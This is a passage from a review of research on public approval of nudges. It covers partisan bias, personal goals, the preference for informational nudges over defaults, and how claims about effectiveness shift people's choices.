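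Automatic saving is the hardest case for a simple version of the rule, because it takes far more money out of people's pay. At a 3% contribution rate, an employee earning $50,000 would save $1,500 a year, 30 times the Red Cross donation. Yet 80% of Americans approved when the government encouraged such defaults, and 71% approved when it required them. Rafaï, Ribaillier and Jullien (2022), in *The impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation*, treat the contrast between retirement saving and carbon fees as typical of the literature.

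People seem to accept a default that moves their money while they aren't paying attention, as long as it doesn't make them poorer. A savings default meets this condition because savers keep their money. Approval therefore depends on what respondents count as a loss. An employee with credit card debt may be worse off with money locked in a pension, and might reasonably see the savings default as a loss.

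The green electricity defaults are a poor test of the rule because, as Sunstein acknowledges, the questions did not specify whether customers would pay extra. Asking about a default that cost customers an extra $10 a month would show whether people make an exception for the environment.

### Partisan nudge bias

Surveys of single policies cannot show how far people's views of a purpose affect their views of the method itself. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested this by keeping the method the same and changing the example. In their first experiment, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five methods:

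- enrolling people automatically
- prompting them to make a concrete plan
- asking them to commit themselves publicly
- stressing what they stand to lose
- telling them what other people do

The researchers randomly paired each method with an example of its use. Some examples served goals liberals tend to favor (food assistance for people on low incomes and safe-sex education), and others served conservative goals (capital gains tax breaks for high earners and school programs on intelligent design). Participants then had to put the example aside and judge the method "as a general approach to public policy". They rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it seemed.

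Participants did not put the example aside. According to the fitted model, very liberal participants rated a method 0.62 standard deviations higher after a liberal example than after a conservative one. Very conservative participants rated it 0.26 standard deviations higher after a conservative example than after a liberal one. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.62 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 73rd. People near the political center moved much less. Tannenbaum and colleagues call this pattern partisan nudge bias.

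A second experiment, with 355 adults, varied the politician associated with the nudge instead of its purpose. Everyone read about a law encouraging employers to enroll staff in pension plans. Some were told that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had, both of which were true. Very liberal participants favored automatic enrollment by 0.51 standard deviations more when the law was linked to Obama, and very conservative participants favored it by 0.60 more when it was linked to Bush. Tannenbaum and colleagues excluded 73 people who already knew of the law. Including them raises the p-value from 0.05 to 0.12, which makes this result less secure because the pattern could more easily be due to chance.

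Experience in government did not seem to protect people from the bias. Tannenbaum and colleagues also surveyed 107 senior state and local officials who were about to take a course at Harvard, most of whom had the authority to affect policy directly. Those at the liberal extreme rated automatic enrollment 0.73 standard deviations higher when the example was food assistance than when it was tax breaks. Those at the conservative extreme rated it 0.85 higher when the example was tax breaks (p = 0.017). Among 48 city mayors, who compared safe-sex education with intelligent design, the estimates were larger, at 0.86 and 1.00. But with so few mayors, the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.079), and the larger estimates don't show that mayors are more partisan than other people.

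When Tannenbaum and colleagues removed the political examples and the names of presidents, the gap between liberals and conservatives disappeared. The correlation between political orientation and attitudes to nudges was 0.00 in the first experiment and −0.06 in the second. Some people did object on principle, as participants with stronger libertarian views rated the methods lower even without an example (a correlation of −0.22). But when there was an example, participants' opinions of its goal predicted their ratings of the method better (0.30) than their libertarianism did (−0.10).

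"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of this. A conservative who reads that officials use defaults to enroll people in food assistance learns how officials are likely to use defaults, and could reasonably become warier of letting them do it. Sunstein makes a similar point. Whether or not the reaction is bias, the random assignment shows that an example's purpose changes what people say about a method, at least in the United States, where these purposes sharply divide the parties.

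### Most people's interests, political values and personal goals

The common claim that people approve of nudges that fit "their" goals or values can mean several things. If the canteen manager makes fruit the default dessert, one customer may support the change because she thinks it will be good for most of the staff, another because she favors public health measures in general, and a third because he is trying to eat less sugar himself. A single person can hold all three views, but can also hold one without the others. Someone who has no intention of giving up pudding may still think that fruit is a better default for the staff as a whole, and someone on a diet may think that lunch is none of an employer's business.

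Sunstein's second principle concerns most people's interests, but he did not measure whether the nudges matched them. The United Way item stated what most employees wanted, and for the other policies he inferred the match from the answers. He admits that his data cannot show whether respondents reject nudges that conflict with their own interests or nudges that conflict with most people's, because respondents probably assume the two are the same.

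Tannenbaum and colleagues measured political values directly, by asking participants about their political orientation and whether they supported each goal. These were public goals, which people can support without expecting to benefit personally, as when a well-paid liberal supports enrolling poor families in food assistance.

**Personal goals.** Few researchers have asked whether people accept a nudge because it helps with something they are trying to do. Felsen and colleagues came close by asking respondents whether they wanted help with a decision. Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, studied nudges aimed at respondents' own health and wellbeing, but the factors they compared were transparency, the designer and arguments about effectiveness. The most direct evidence comes from van Gestel, Adriaanse and de Ridder (2021), in *Who accepts nudges?*

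In December 2020, 301 British adults took an online survey, half of them about healthy eating and half about sustainable eating. They first rated their reasons for eating such a diet. Some reasons reflected autonomous motivation, meaning that the person endorsed the behavior for herself, such as wanting to take responsibility for her own health. Others reflected controlled motivation, such as pressure from other people. Participants then rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how far they would accept, appreciate and support three changes an employer might make to workplace lunches. Average acceptance was 71 for a buffet that put the foods being encouraged first, 50 for smaller plates, and 43 for lunch orders that were vegetarian unless the employee said otherwise.

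People with more autonomous motivation were more accepting of all three nudges. With the other measures held constant, each additional standard deviation of autonomous motivation was associated with about 13 points more acceptance of the buffet, 10 points more of the vegetarian default and 7 points more of the smaller plates. Controlled motivation didn't predict acceptance of any of the three, and self-control predicted acceptance only of the smaller plates. Acceptance was therefore linked more to already wanting to eat that way than to having trouble with self-control.

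Van Gestel and colleagues also asked how far each measure was "in line with your own goal". The answers correlated with acceptance at 0.81 for the default, 0.76 for the plates and 0.65 for the buffet, much stronger than any correlation they found for motivation. These figures probably overstate the importance of personal goals. Participants rated goal fit and acceptance of the same policy together, on the same kind of slider, and someone who dislikes a policy may well say it doesn't match her goals. The motivation questions are better evidence because participants answered them before they read about any nudge.

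Even the motivation result has limits. Van Gestel and colleagues did not assign participants their goals, and they describe the study as exploratory, with no hypotheses set in advance. More than half of the participants were unemployed or working entirely from home, so a change to the office buffet would not have affected them much. Above all, people who are keen to eat healthily probably also think that healthy eating is a good public aim. The study did not measure that opinion, so it cannot show whether people accepted the buffet because it would help them personally or because they approved of the employer's aim.

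The evidence that people approve of nudges whose public purpose they support is considerably stronger than the evidence about personal goals. It includes large differences in approval between otherwise similar policies in a nationally representative survey, and experiments in which researchers assigned the purpose at random. It is stronger more because of how the studies were designed than because of the size of the effects. Autonomous motivation predicted acceptance of the buffet at least as well as opinions of a policy goal predicted attitudes in Tannenbaum and colleagues' work. An equally good test of personal goals would keep a nudge's public purpose the same and vary whether it serves something the participant has said she wants.

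People can approve of a measure that serves no personal goal of theirs. *Do people like financial nudges?* (van den Akker and Sunstein, 2025) cites a systematic review of government measures to change health behavior, which found that support was highest among people who did not engage in the behavior. Nonsmokers, for example, support measures against smoking even though they don't need help quitting. Among smokers, however, evidence that Sunstein cites suggests that those who want to quit are more likely to favor restrictions than those who don't. Personal goals may therefore matter mostly among the people whose behavior a policy is meant to change, and national approval rates don't separate these people from everyone else.

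### Did the researchers pick popular policies?

How much support a survey finds for nudges depends on which ones it asks about. People like calorie labels and road safety nudges but dislike presidential propaganda. Sunstein deliberately wrote some items to offend, and he says his choice of questions explains why there were few nudges that Republicans liked more than Democrats did. When he asked separately about requiring women to see a sonogram and hear the fetal heartbeat before an abortion, 70% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats approved.

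In his own figures, average approval depends on which policies are counted. The same Americans' approval averages 54% across all 34 policies, 63% for the 13 that he and Reisch later used in Europe, and 49% for the 21 they dropped. The dropped policies include the Democratic registration default, the Christian census default and the campaign against criticizing the president. The international surveys include hardly any nudges with illegitimate goals, so they provide little evidence about whether people elsewhere reject such nudges.

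The wording of a purpose may affect approval too. Rafaï and colleagues point out that some surveys describe a nudge as encouraging good behavior and others as reducing bad behavior, without a consistent rule. In their experiment with 171 people, changing this description had mixed effects. Van den Akker and Sunstein found a clearer difference among 2,100 Australians. They preferred financial nudges described as helping people save to ones described in terms of spending, even though spending less is a way to save.

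This objection seriously weakens the claim that people like nudges in general. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that people support most nudges of the kind democratic governments have adopted or seriously considered, though governments presumably avoid proposals they expect voters to hate. It is also much less of a problem for the claim that purposes matter. Adding ten popular labels to the list would raise average approval, but it would not close the gap between the two surname defaults or between automatic saving and an automatic donation.

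A little evidence from nudges described without a particular purpose suggests that their popularity does not come entirely from the popular causes researchers choose for them. Participants whom Tannenbaum and colleagues gave no political example generally rated the five methods above the midpoint of the scale. These participants were online workers with an average age of 32, and two-thirds were men, so the result may not hold for Americans in general.

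## Deliberative nudges are liked better than automatic ones

A canteen manager who wants healthier lunches can put up calorie labels or rearrange the counter, and surveys usually find more support for the labels. A common explanation is that people want to make their own decisions and resent influences that bypass their thinking. The evidence for the preference is fairly good, especially where researchers compare information with defaults, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker.

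### Choosing between two employers

Felsen and colleagues expected people to find conscious influences more acceptable than subconscious ones. They recruited 2,775 people, about 30 years old on average, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Each person read one of ten stories. The stories covered eating, shopping, exercise, investing and productivity at work, with a "conscious" and a "subconscious" version for each subject.

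Respondents rated on a nine-point scale how much each program would attract them to an employer that offered it, or to a credit card company in the shopping story. These ratings measure attraction more than approval, since someone could find a program acceptable and still give it no weight when choosing a job.

Felsen and colleagues first analyzed only the respondents whose understanding of the program matched its description. These respondents found the conscious version more attractive in four of the five scenarios. For eating, the conscious program averaged 6.81 and the subconscious one 6.33. Both averages are above the midpoint of 5, so even the subconscious program made the job more appealing.

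Productivity at work was the one topic on which respondents did not prefer the conscious program. An early version of the story left it unclear who would benefit. Felsen and colleagues rewrote it so that the gains clearly went to the worker and not the company, but respondents still showed no preference. They suggest that people may regard some decisions as less their own, and so mind less when something else shapes those decisions. But each topic had only one pair of stories, so the cause could equally be some detail of the productivity pair.

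They also argue that where the public is indifferent between the two kinds of influence, policymakers may use whichever works better, even if it is covert. The productivity result only weakly supports using covert methods in offices, because the average difference can be near zero even if a minority minds a great deal.

Felsen and colleagues asked respondents to rate how far their decisions under the program would reflect their "authentic preferences". In all five scenarios, those who saw the influence as more conscious expected more authentic decisions, but the correlations were modest, from 0.11 for productivity to 0.25 for investing. Authenticity was more closely related to the program's appeal, with correlations from 0.32 for productivity to 0.57 for exercise. People may well want decisions that feel like their own, but how conscious an influence seems explains little of whether they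 expect to make such decisions. Even the stronger correlations should be read with some caution, because people who like a program may rate it highly on whatever the researcher asks next.

**Wanting help.** Before respondents read the story, Felsen and colleagues asked them how much they could use help with such decisions. Those who wanted more help were more attracted to the program, whether it was conscious or subconscious. The preference for conscious influence varied with wanting help only in the eating scenario, where it was stronger among people who wanted less help. The p-value was 0.039, and with five scenarios there is about a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05 even if wanting help never matters. Petrescu and colleagues also asked people whether they needed help making healthier food choices. After accounting for other beliefs, such as how well the measure would work, they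 found that the answers did not significantly predict acceptance of any of their five measures against sugary drinks.

### Half of the "subconscious" group saw a conscious influence

The exclusions in this experiment were large. Felsen and colleagues' main analysis left out everyone whose view of the influence contradicted its description, which meant half of the "subconscious" group and 17% of the "conscious" group. They then repeated the analysis with everyone included. They describe the two sets of results as similar, but for eating they are not:

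| Scenario | p-value after exclusions | p-value with everyone | Correlation in "subconscious" group | Correlation in "conscious" group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.0064 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Shopping | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Exercise | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Investing | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Productivity | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in favor of the conscious version if the two versions were equally attractive. The correlations are between how conscious respondents thought the influence was and how attractive they found the program.

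The exclusions matter because, within each group, people who saw the influence as conscious generally liked the program more. Dropping them from the "subconscious" group removes many of that program's supporters, while dropping people who saw a subconscious influence from the "conscious" group removes many of that program's critics. Both steps widen the gap. If people who like a program tend to describe it as appealing to conscious thought, the exclusions would produce a gap even if the two stories were equally attractive.

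The 0.48-point gap for eating must come from the reduced sample, because a gap that large among all of the roughly 550 respondents per scenario would have given a p-value far below 0.38. The full groups therefore differed by much less than 0.52 points, the margin by which a separate sample favored the labels when comparing the two cafeterias directly. So the direct comparison no longer confirms the result from separate groups, at least for eating.

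When all participants are included, the evidence for a preference for conscious influence is convincing for shopping and investing. It is borderline for exercise, because Felsen and colleagues used one-sided tests and a two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.05. For eating, there is no sign of this preference. For productivity, the "subconscious" version did slightly better, as the one-sided p-value above 0.5 indicates.

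If half of the readers did not accept that the influence was subconscious, a comparison that includes everyone understates how strongly people would react if they believed it. But the groups in that comparison differ only by chance and by the story they read, so it is the safer guide to whether the story made a difference.

### The same nudge with a different explanation

The stories also differed in the nudge itself, so respondents may have preferred labels to rearranged food without caring how either affects the mind. Petrescu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the explanation of each measure. Respondents were told that it works consciously, that it works non-consciously, or nothing about how it works.

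Petrescu and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 356 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the smallest that Felsen and colleagues had reported. They recruited roughly that number in each country. They avoided the phrase "subconsciously driven bias" from the earlier stories because "subconscious" and "bias" both sound bad. They wrote instead that people would "not be conscious (i.e. not aware)" of how the measure affected them.

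The non-conscious explanation did not make any of the five measures significantly less acceptable than no explanation did, in either country. For the three nudges (smaller portions, differently shaped containers and a different shelf position), its estimated effects were slightly positive in both countries, though none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that any drop in acceptability was at most about five percentage points. Acceptability did not differ reliably between the conscious and non-conscious groups either.

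The experiment could have missed a small effect, partly because the analysis counted only whether each person accepted a measure, not how strongly. Participants may also have paid little attention to the explanation, as many of Felsen and colleagues' respondents seem to have. Even so, this is the most direct test of whether people object to influences they will not notice, and it produced no evidence that they do.

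### Information against defaults

*American attitudes toward nudges* (Jung and Mellers, 2016) reports the largest preference for deliberative nudges. Jung and Mellers surveyed 250 Americans and then another 800, with both samples chosen to match the census on age, sex and income. Respondents could answer that they supported a policy, that they opposed it, or that it depended on the details. They then rated their certainty, which gave a scale from −3 to +3.

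The first survey covered 13 nudges, nine automatic and four deliberative. The second used five closer pairs. In each pair, the government required a company to set a default or to provide information for the same purpose, except that for organ donation the government ran the program itself. These are the percentages who supported each version:

| Purpose | Information | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement saving | 88 | 57 |
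| Medical insurance | 88 | 57 |
| Paying credit card bills in full | 82 | 41 |
| Organ donation | 82 | 39 |
| Reusing hotel towels | 82 | 61 |

The average gap between deliberative and automatic nudges is 33 percentage points, or about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. The scale gap changed little when Jung and Mellers varied how they described the benefits. But each respondent rated all ten policies, and seeing both versions of the same policy may have widened the gap, as joint evaluation did in Davidai and Shafir's work.

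The hotel pair shows how hard it is to isolate reactions to the default. In both versions, the hotel washes only the towels that guests leave on the floor. The government requires this policy in one version, and in the other it requires the hotel to inform guests about it. Support differs by 21 points even though the default is the same. Some respondents may therefore have been objecting to the government's order or welcoming the explanation, rather than reacting to the default.

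Respondents also rated how much each policy threatened autonomy, from 0 to 6. In the second survey, defaults averaged 3.36 and information averaged 1.94. In the first, which included a wider variety of nudges, automatic nudges averaged 3.40 and deliberative ones averaged 3.28. So defaults seem considerably more threatening than information, but automatic nudges as a class do not seem much more threatening than deliberative ones.

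In a statistical model of the second survey, perceived threat accounted for about a quarter of the gap in support between defaults and information. Respondents also saw information as more necessary for changing behavior, and this belief accounted for nearly half of the gap. Jung and Mellers tested each perception separately, so these shares overlap and cannot be added. People may also call a policy necessary because they already support it.

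Jung and Mellers also asked how far each nudge sent the right message, namely that people are capable of making their own decisions. This rating may be closer to what bothers people about defaults than perceived threat is. Information nudges averaged 4.06 and defaults 2.51, a slightly larger gap than for perceived threat.

**Who opposes nudges.** Jung and Mellers also measured political views and several personality traits. Individualists want the government to leave people to look after themselves. Reactant people are annoyed when others impose goals on them and tend to do the opposite. The table gives the correlation of each disposition with support for nudges, so a negative number means more opposition:

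| Disposition | First survey, automatic | First survey, deliberative | Second survey, automatic | Second survey, deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.14 |
| Conservatism | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Desire for control | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Reactance | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Empathy | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Individualism was the best predictor of opposition overall, and it predicted opposition to both kinds of nudge. Individualists tended to see nudges as unnecessary and as sending the wrong message, which suggests they object to government nudging in general. Conservatives were somewhat more opposed in the first survey, but the correlations in the second were too weak to be significant.

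Jung and Mellers conclude that reactant people and those with a strong desire for control oppose automatic nudges but not deliberative ones. The figures from both surveys support this for desire for control, but not for reactance. The first survey found practically no relationship between reactance and support for nudges. In the second, reactance correlated with support for the two kinds of nudge almost equally, at −0.18 and −0.15. With 800 respondents, both correlations would be clearly different from zero in an ordinary significance test.

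### A recent test with financial nudges

The preference is much smaller in the most recent of these studies. Van den Akker and Sunstein surveyed 2,100 Australians and analyzed the answers of 1,891. They wrote 18 descriptions of ways to help people save more or spend less, and a second version of each that added an explanation of how it worked. Each participant saw eight of the 36 descriptions and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with six statements about each, including "I approve of this intervention".

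Participants rated deliberative nudges 0.15 points higher than automatic ones on approval, 0.16 points higher on ethics, and 0.13 points lower on manipulation. These differences are statistically significant but small. Individual approval ratings had a standard deviation of 1.13 points, so the difference in approval is less than one-seventh of a standard deviation. Both kinds of nudge averaged above the neutral point of 3.

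Twelve of the 18 basic descriptions were automatic nudges and six were deliberative, an imbalance that does not by itself favor either type. But van den Akker and Sunstein acknowledge that the two sets contain different tools without close counterparts, so a few unpopular items can create a gap between the types. One automatic nudge let customers hide their account balance, or see only a range, so that they would spend less. Its average approval was 2.90, the lowest of all. Automatic bill payment, also an automatic nudge, averaged 3.17.

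Averaging the published figures for all 36 descriptions gives deliberative nudges an advantage of about 0.14 points. Excluding the four descriptions of hidden balances reduces it to 0.08, and also excluding the two descriptions of automatic bill payment reduces it to 0.04. Much of the difference therefore comes from two tools, one of which works by withholding information about the customer's own money.

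Some classifications are also debatable. The automatic nudges included personalized feedback, such as telling customers how much they had spent on takeaway coffee, and asking people to decide, before a tax refund arrived, how much of it to save. Both seem to inform people or prompt them to reflect. Counting them as deliberative would raise the advantage only slightly, to about 0.18 points, so their classification does not explain why the advantage is so small.

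Participants responded differently to different defaults. Their approval of a preselected option for credit card repayments was about 0.10 points lower than their approval of the other nudges, but they were more willing than average to use a default that opened a savings account alongside a new customer's everyday account. The most popular automatic nudge was a regular transfer from a person's pay into savings. Its average approval was 3.75, the same as for the most popular deliberative nudge, feedback on progress toward a savings goal.

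Van den Akker works for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study, and the study tested nudges that the bank had used or was considering. The bank has an interest in hearing that customers like its methods but less reason to favor one kind of nudge over another, so the conflict of interest matters more for the favorable averages than for the comparison between deliberative and automatic nudges. The researchers had also registered their prediction about deliberative nudges in advance. They later changed the statistical model, but the original model gives deliberative nudges nearly the same advantage, 0.14 points.

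### Defaults in five domains

If some tools are much less popular than others, researchers need to compare several of them for the same purposes. Turetski, Rondina and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental investigation into whether choice architecture interventions are considered ethical*, did this with five tools:

- defaults
- incentives
- reminders
- making information more salient
- telling people what others do

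They combined each tool with five domains: organ donation, retirement saving, flu shots, flood insurance and electric vehicles. They also varied the last sentence of each description, for example to stress that the measure was effective or that people could easily resist it. This made 125 scenarios, and each participant rated five on seven-point scales.

Participants rated defaults as less acceptable on average than each of the other four tools, and as more threatening to autonomy. The tool affected acceptability much more clearly than the domain did (chi-square statistics of 283 and 26, each with four degrees of freedom), and the closing sentence had no significant overall effect. The ranking of the tools varied somewhat between domains, but Turetski and colleagues found that defaults were among the least acceptable tools in almost every situation. Participants still found most of the scenarios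 acceptable.

The journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected data, so they could not choose their main tests after seeing the answers. However, they kept only 483 of the roughly 1,245 people they recruited, mostly because the others failed attention checks, some of which asked participants to remember which tool they had read about in each domain. The results therefore describe unusually attentive readers. The researchers also forgot to include the questions about age, sex and country, so it is impossible to know whom the sample represents.

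### Automatic processing, unawareness or defaults?

Someone who prefers the calorie label to the rearranged counter may dislike automatic influence, being influenced without knowing it, or the particular tool. Surveys that compare a label with a default cannot separate these reasons, because a default usually works automatically, may go unnoticed, and decides the outcome for anyone who does nothing.

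Unawareness has the least support as a general explanation for this preference. When Petrescu and colleagues told people that the same measure would work without their awareness, people accepted it just as readily. That result concerns shelves, portions and containers, which people can see even if they do not notice the effect. It may not extend to influences nobody could detect, such as the subliminal cinema advertisements that Europeans liked less than open messages.

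An aversion to automatic processing would explain why people usually prefer informational nudges, but not why support varies so much among automatic ones. In Jung and Mellers' first survey, 58% supported displaying healthy food prominently in grocery stores, 33% supported an organ donation default, and 20% supported road markings that make drivers feel they are speeding up. All three work automatically. British participants in van Gestel and colleagues' survey also accepted a rearranged buffet much more readily than a vegetarian default, which they judged the most intrusive and least effective of the study's three nudges.

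Some deliberative nudges are unpopular even though they inform people. Only 26% of Jung and Mellers' respondents supported government websites on which people could track their energy use, credit card bills and other spending. Many worried about privacy or did not trust the government with the information.

These results are best explained by people objecting to particular tools, most clearly defaults. A default makes the decision for a person unless she steps in, while a label leaves it to her. This difference would explain why people with a strong desire for control opposed automatic nudges but not deliberative ones, and why respondents thought defaults sent the wrong message about people's ability to decide. It would also explain why people object less to a rearranged buffet, since customers still have to pick up their own food.

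People still approve of some automatic nudges. Large majorities of Americans approved of pension defaults in Sunstein's survey, and Australians were happy to have a savings account opened for them. People seem to mind a default less when they would have wanted the result anyway. A better test would describe the same default to everyone and separately vary whether people notice it and whether they must confirm the choice before it takes effect. If confirmation raised approval and noticing did not, people would be objecting to losing control of the decision rather than to being influenced without noticing.

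## Whether people accept automatic nudges when they work better

Canteen customers may like calorie labels but keep eating pudding. If an automatic nudge, such as making fruit the default, works better, customers who preferred the labels have a reason to reconsider. Several researchers have tested whether people do, by telling them how well each nudge works and asking them to choose. Some switch to the automatic nudge, but in several of these comparisons more than half still preferred information.

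### Sunstein's forced choices

Sunstein (2016), in *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between an automatic nudge and a deliberative one with the same purpose. To reduce smoking, they chose between graphic warnings and factual information about the risks; to raise retirement saving, between automatic enrollment and financial education at work; and to promote green energy, between automatic enrollment and an educational campaign. Another question was about saving water.

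Some respondents chose without any information about how well the nudges worked. Sunstein asked others to assume that the automatic nudge was "significantly more effective". These are the results, in percent:

| Purpose | Prefer automatic, no information | Prefer automatic, "significantly more effective" | Still prefer deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less smoking | 45 | 57 | 43 |
| Retirement saving | 43 | 55 | 45 |
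| Green energy | 26 | 38 | 62 |
| Saving water | 32 | 42 | 58 |

Without information about effectiveness, majorities chose the deliberative nudge every time. Sunstein's earlier survey found high approval of pension and green electricity defaults, but the two results are compatible because people can find a default acceptable and still prefer education.

The claim about effectiveness raised support for the automatic nudge by 10 to 12 percentage points on each question. This produced a majority for the automatic nudge on smoking and saving, but not on energy or water, where it had started much further behind. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded in surprisingly similar ways across a range of subjects. Party mattered much more in Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiments, but they had chosen nudges with purposes that divide the parties.

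The last column of the table shows that between 43% and 62% of respondents still preferred the deliberative nudge when given the claim. On average, 63.5% preferred it without information and 52% with the claim, so it kept about four-fifths of its support. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this. If a fifth of respondents had picked at random, they would have added ten points to each side, and 41% of the careful respondents on smoking and 65% on energy would still have preferred the deliberative nudge.

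However, these people might switch if the automatic nudge were effective enough. "Significantly more effective" could mean that a nudge persuades 5% more people or twice as many. Someone who imagined a small advantage might choose education but change her mind if she learned that the default would double the number of savers.

Voter registration, childhood obesity and abortion produced different patterns, and each differs from the other four subjects in a way that could matter. Automatic registration leaves people as free as before to decide whether and how to vote, so those who value making that decision themselves lose little. A nudge against childhood obesity may steer children, whom most people don't expect to make every decision for themselves. With abortion, people disagree about the goal itself. Those who don't want the government to discourage abortion have reason to prefer the less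 effective nudge, so telling them that one nudge is more effective may make them like it less.

### How much effectiveness people will give up

A researcher who wants to know how much effectiveness people would give up has to state an amount. Arad and Rubinstein (2018) did this in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, which reports online experiments with students at universities in Germany, Israel and the United States.

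In one experiment, Arad and Rubinstein asked participants to choose between two government measures. The government could require restaurants to list their dishes from most to least healthy, or provide a smartphone app with nutritional information about every menu. Arad and Rubinstein explained that people tend to choose items near the top of a list. They defined effectiveness as the share of the population whose consumption of unhealthy food would fall below a harmful level. Each participant filled in a table with a choice for each level of the menu order's effectiveness, while the app's effectiveness stayed the same.

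A participant who always picked the more effective measure showed no attachment to either method. One who picked the app even in rows where the menu order worked better was giving up some public health to get the method she preferred. Another experiment used the same kind of table to compare green labels on healthy food in workplace cafeterias with background music. Participants learned that the music would unconsciously lead people to avoid unhealthy food. The results, in percent, were:

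| Choice | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **App or menu order** | | | |
| Always the more effective measure | 50 | 55 | 66 |
| App, even when less effective | 37 | 35 | 21 |
| Menu order, even when less effective | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| **Green labels or background music** | | | |
| Always the more effective measure | 34 | 33 | 44 |
| Labels, even when less effective | 61 | 67 | 55 |
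| Music, even when less effective | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Almost half of those who favored the app despite lower effectiveness would accept a loss of at least 12%. If that proportion was similar in each country, these firm supporters of information made up about one in six participants in Germany and Israel and one in ten in the United States. They are far fewer than the 43% to 62% who did not change their minds in response to Sunstein's claim.

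Some of the difference probably comes from the nudges, since enrolling people automatically makes a decision for them and reordering a menu doesn't. The samples also differed, since Arad and Rubinstein recruited only undergraduates. A table in which only effectiveness changes from row to row also draws attention to it, which may have encouraged people to choose on that basis.

The menu experiment also left out the people most hostile to government action. Before showing the table, Arad and Rubinstein asked whether the government should do anything about people's eating habits, and participants who said no made no comparisons. They were 19% of participants in Germany, 14% in Israel and 25% in the United States. Adding them to the supporters of the less effective app gives about 49% of all participants in Germany, 44% in Israel and 41% in the United States. So a large minority wanted either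 no action or a weaker measure that only informs people, although in the United States most of this group wanted no action.

### Refusing a plan because the government chose it

An automatic nudge may lose some of its effect if people resent it. Arad and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a workplace savings account that paid an attractive interest rate and locked money away for ten years. Employees normally chose each month how much to save, up to 8% of salary. Under a new arrangement, the employer would deduct 8% automatically until the employee canceled.

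One group could choose to join the arrangement, with no government involvement. Two other groups imagined that the government had required employers to enroll everyone, and said whether they would leave. The two groups differed only in whether they first rated how they felt about the government's rule. The figures are the percentages who ended up in the arrangement:

| Situation | Germany | Israel | United States |
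|---|---|---|---|
| Would join by choice | 74 | 79 | 78 |
| Would stay after enrollment, feelings asked first | 42 | 70 | 60 |
| Would stay after enrollment, feelings asked afterwards | 55 | 68 | 65 |

Participation under the government's rule was lower by 19 to 32 percentage points in Germany, 13 to 18 in the United States and 9 to 11 in Israel. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that some participants were reacting against pressure from the government. These gaps are net figures, so if automatic enrollment also kept in some people who would never have joined on their own, the number who refused a plan they would otherwise have wanted is larger than the gap.

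The order of the countries fits this explanation. Across all three groups, 53% of Germans, 42% of Americans and 28% of Israelis felt negatively about the government's rule, and the gaps in participation follow the same order. But the experiment didn't include an employer that set the default on its own initiative, so some participants may have been objecting to automatic enrollment by anyone. The groups also answered different questions, so people who prefer the more active option in an imaginary situation would join in the first group and leave in the others, which would produce the same gap.

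Arad and Rubinstein think that inviting people to join a pension plan might sometimes work better than enrolling them, but their result also doesn't show that pension defaults backfire. Leaving an imaginary plan takes one click, while leaving a real one means finding the form, and defaults work largely because people put that off.

Among participants who said they would join by choice, 59% in Germany, 42% in the United States and 26% in Israel still felt negatively about the government enrolling everyone. Among those who would not have joined, the figures were 85%, 74% and 64%. People who want the result are more tolerant of a default, but many still dislike it.

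### Side by side or one at a time

Sunstein's respondents saw two nudges together, as did Arad and Rubinstein's participants when they filled in the tables. Davidai and Shafir found that this format lowers support for nudges, and it also makes them seem more paternalistic. But when Davidai and Shafir told people how a nudge and a traditional policy compared in effectiveness, people were willing to endorse nudges even when they saw the two side by side.

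Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, discusses a common reason for such reversals. Some features of an option are hard to assess without a comparison, so people give them little weight when they see the option alone. One such feature may be how much a default reduces a person's control over the decision.

Effectiveness is also hard to judge without a comparison. If a nudge cuts sugar consumption by 4%, most people don't know whether that is a lot, but if they also learn that a label cuts it by 1%, they can see that the nudge does four times as much. This may be why Turetski and colleagues found no significant effect on acceptability when they ended a description by stressing that the measure worked, whereas Sunstein's comparative claim moved 10 to 12 people in every 100.

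Comparing a default side by side with an alternative makes both its intrusiveness and its effectiveness easier to see. If researchers describe only the methods, people will notice the loss of control but have to guess at the benefit. A ministry deciding between a default and an education campaign would learn most from a survey that describes both and states what each is likely to achieve.

### The food nudges that work best

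Outside such experiments, people usually approve or disapprove of a nudge without reliable information about its effects. The systematic review *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* found that people most readily accept the least intrusive measures, which are often the least effective.

The marketing researchers Romain Cadario and Pierre Chandon examined this problem for healthy eating. They first combined the results of 96 field experiments, in which researchers had measured what people bought or ate in real shops, cafeterias and restaurants. Chandon, in *Epicurean Food Marketing*, converts the results into the reduction in daily calories that one could expect from each of seven types of nudge:

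| Nudge | Example | Expected reduction in kilocalories per day |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive labels | Calorie and fat content on a menu board | 54 |
| Visibility | Healthy food near the till | 70 |
| Evaluative labels | Green and red stickers | 91 |
| Healthy eating calls | A waiter asks whether the customer wants vegetables | 129 |
| Pleasure appeals | More appetizing descriptions of healthy food | 172 |
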